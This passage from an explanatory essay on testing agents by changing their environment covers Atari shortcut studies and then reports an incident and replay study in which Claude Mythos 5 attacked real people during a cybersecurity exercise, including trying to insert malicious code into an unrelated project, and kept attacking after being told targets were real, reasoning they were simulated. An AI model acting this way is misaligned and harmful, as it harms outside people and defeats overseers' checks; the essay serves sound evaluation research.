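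If the score does not affect how the game runs, changing it in the game's state has the same effect as painting a different number into every frame. The two changes differ for objects that the game's rules act on, such as enemies.

The third hypothesis was that enemies become more salient as they approach because the agent has learned to avoid them. When the researchers moved enemies closer or farther away, saliency had almost no correlation with distance (at most 0.063 in either direction). This test measured the saliency maps, not the agent's movements, so the agent may still have been avoiding nearby enemies.

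Changing the state can have side effects too. Atrey and colleagues call an intervention "fat-hand" if it unintentionally alters something else that matters. In their example, moving the player would also change its distance from every enemy.

### Pong agents that follow the opponent

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth. In the Atari version, the opponent's paddle follows the ball's height with a slight delay, so their heights are more than 99% correlated. An agent can therefore play well by watching either the ball or the opponent's paddle.

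In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found that a Pong agent compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. They could see this because people can read the agent's decisions. It receives a list of objects, computes relations such as distances, and chooses its action with a decision tree. Saliency maps of ordinary agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so those agents had seemed to play sensibly.

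Two modified games tested the finding. In NoEnemy, the opponent is invisible but keeps playing. In LazyEnemy, it remains visible but stands still after returning the ball. To produce LazyEnemy, the program reads the ball's horizontal speed from the game's memory and, whenever the ball is moving towards the agent, resets the opponent's vertical position to its previous value.

NoEnemy changes every observation but not the rules. The scores of both kinds of agent fell to about the level of random play. The ball was still visible and the opponent was no better than before, so the drop must have come from what the agents saw. But we can't tell from NoEnemy alone whether they needed the information in the opponent's position or reacted badly to a picture with a paddle missing.

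LazyEnemy avoids that objection because both paddles stay in the picture. It changes the opponent's behavior, which breaks the link between the height of the opponent's paddle and the height of the ball. The opponent is no harder to beat, yet scores fell in this game too, so the two games together are stronger evidence than either alone.

The remedy was to delete the opponent from the agent's list of objects before training. The new agent could play both the original game and NoEnemy, which shows that a player doesn't need to see the opponent.

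### Simpler games and rewritten rules

A change to the environment can make a game harder, in which case a lower score is only weak evidence of what the agent had relied on. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) therefore mostly uses changes that should make games easier. Its collection, HackAtari, has more than 224 variations of Atari games. One stops the cars on a road that a chicken has to cross, and another removes the monkeys and coconuts that threaten a kangaroo.

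About 130 people tested the difficulty of the variations. Each practised one of 15 games, then played the original and a variation. People did better on the variation in 13 games and worse in two, Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. The standard agents usually did much worse on the variations. Even IMPALA, which held up best, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games.

Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts. The human results rule out greater difficulty as the explanation for the drop in performance in most games, but a drop doesn't identify a shortcut. An agent that has learned to wait for a gap in moving traffic may wait forever when the cars are parked, although waiting was a sound rule in training. Pong provides better evidence because the researchers started with a specific hypothesis and chose changes to test it.

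HackAtari overwrites the game's memory, so it can change only what the game stores there. It can't move the kangaroo's ladders, for instance, because their positions are fixed outside that memory. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, October 2026) presents rewritten versions of more than 45 Atari games that avoid this limit. A tester can move the ladders, redraw the characters, penalise punching or turn a bonus into a penalty. The program can change the rules before a game starts or adjust the state after each step.

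They trained agents on 15 unmodified games and tested them on modified ones without further training. Performance usually fell again. The rewritten games are similar to the originals but not identical, so testers have to train new agents rather than reuse ones trained on the originals, but 100 million steps of training take less than an hour on one graphics processor. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses both kinds of test, shifting the picture within the frame and applying HackAtari's changes to the games.

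### Statements, tool outputs and real situations

A language model agent learns about its situation from text, and a tester can intervene in three places. Suppose the agent has to free space on a server, and the tester wants to know whether the agent is more willing to delete a folder if the folder has a backup.

- **Change a statement.** The tester adds "this folder has a backup" to the agent's instructions or notes. The agent can still check and find no backup.
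- **Change a tool's output.** The backup program reports a copy that doesn't exist. Another program may contradict the report, and deleting the folder still destroys the files.
- **Change the real situation.** The tester makes a backup. Every working tool can then confirm it, and the agent can restore the folder after deleting it.

Unlike an edited video frame, which is gone at the next step, a sentence stays in the agent's context, where later tool outputs may support or contradict it. Like the changed prompts discussed earlier, the sentence is evidence about the situation but doesn't determine it. A false tool output also creates work for the tester, who has to keep the backup's size, date and contents the same whenever the agent checks again.

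Agents are sometimes told something false about their environment by accident. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described four such incidents in cybersecurity tests built by one partner. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet, so its actions could affect real systems.

### The UK AI Security Institute's replay

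Another incident led to a deliberate experiment with such statements. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave several models a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of these were among Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

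During the original run, Mythos 5 described the people it targeted as simulated. To test whether it would have stopped if it had known they were real, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the run from a point just before the attack.

Long tasks produce more text than a model can keep, so the system periodically replaces the older text with a summary. The researchers edited this summary by first replacing misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, then adding from 0 to 16 clarifications. These said or implied that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. The researchers tested nine different numbers of clarifications and ran the model 25 times for each. Another AI system, which had no internet access, simulated the tools' replies based on the original record.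 In separate tests, the researchers asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But its attack rate didn't fall, and with all 16 clarifications it continued the attack in all 25 runs. A small effect is still possible, because a model that stopped 11% of the time would have no stops in 25 runs about once in 20 experiments. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

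The experiment changed a statement and simulated the tools' outputs. The replay was a simulation, so the model could harm nobody. The added sentences were true of the original incident but false of the replay, so a model that treated them as false would have been correct.

This doesn't affect the narrow finding that the clarifications failed to lower the attack rate. But the stronger claim that Mythos 5 knowingly attacks real people is true only if the model believed the clarifications while it was acting.

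### Did the sentence change the model's belief?

At least four explanations fit the unchanged attack rate, and they predict different things:

| Explanation | What we should then see |
|---|---|
| The model didn't take in the clarifications. | Its answers to direct questions stay the same. |
| It took them in but stopped relying on them while working. | Its answers change at first, then drift back during the task. |
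| It believed them throughout and attacked anyway. | It keeps saying that the maintainer is real, even during the attack. |
| It suspected that the replay was staged. | Its reasoning mentions a test or invented tool outputs. |

The changed answers and the effect of the explicit ban both count against the first explanation. The ban's effect shows that text in the summary could change the model's behaviour.

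There is some evidence for the second. In the runs with 16 clarifications, Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 after every turn whether the maintainer was real. As the task went on, it more often answered that the maintainer was simulated, although nothing it had found supported this. It also gave poor reasons. In 90% of its answers it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files in their projects. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated. They call this a form of motivated reasoning, probably driven by a tendency to complete the assigned task.

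The third explanation may hold in some runs. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. But in many of those passages the model also stated that the target was simulated, and in the other runs it never raised the issue. A model can give the right answer when asked and still not consider the question while working, just as the CoinRun critic's estimates didn't match what the agent did.

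The evidence for the fourth comes from a related experiment with 100 invented scenarios, in which Mythos 5 attempted the final stage of an attack in 60% of runs. It said in fewer than 10% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2%. When asked afterwards about the purpose of the exercise, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of runs that the tool results were fabricated, so the researchers left it out of their main analysis of the replay.

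Direct questions are a limited measure because a question can make the model consider something it had been ignoring, and the results also depend on the wording. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where they said an attack would harm real people. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, just three showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their actions. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, but the researchers think this may be partly because it more often suspected an alignment test.

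Harmless choices that depend on the same belief would be better evidence. If the model believes the maintainer is a person, it should expect a reply to take hours and perhaps not to come at night, whereas an automated character might reply within seconds. A tester could check whether the clarifications change how long the model waits, or which reply it predicts, during the task. If they do and the attack rate doesn't change, the model probably has the belief but isn't acting on it when deciding whether to attack. If they don't, the clarifications may have changed only its answers to questions.

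The tester could also change what the tools report. When Mythos 5 held back in the 100 scenarios, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as trouble creating an account, and rarely the harm. Removing an obstacle might therefore change its behaviour more than adding another sentence about the maintainer, though the researchers didn't test this.

Changing the real situation is harder, because nobody should expose an unsuspecting person to an attack to make the statement true. A tester could instead recruit a volunteer to maintain a real but isolated project that nobody else uses. The clarifications would then be true and the tools could report what happened, but the model might still notice how few people use the project and conclude that someone had staged it.
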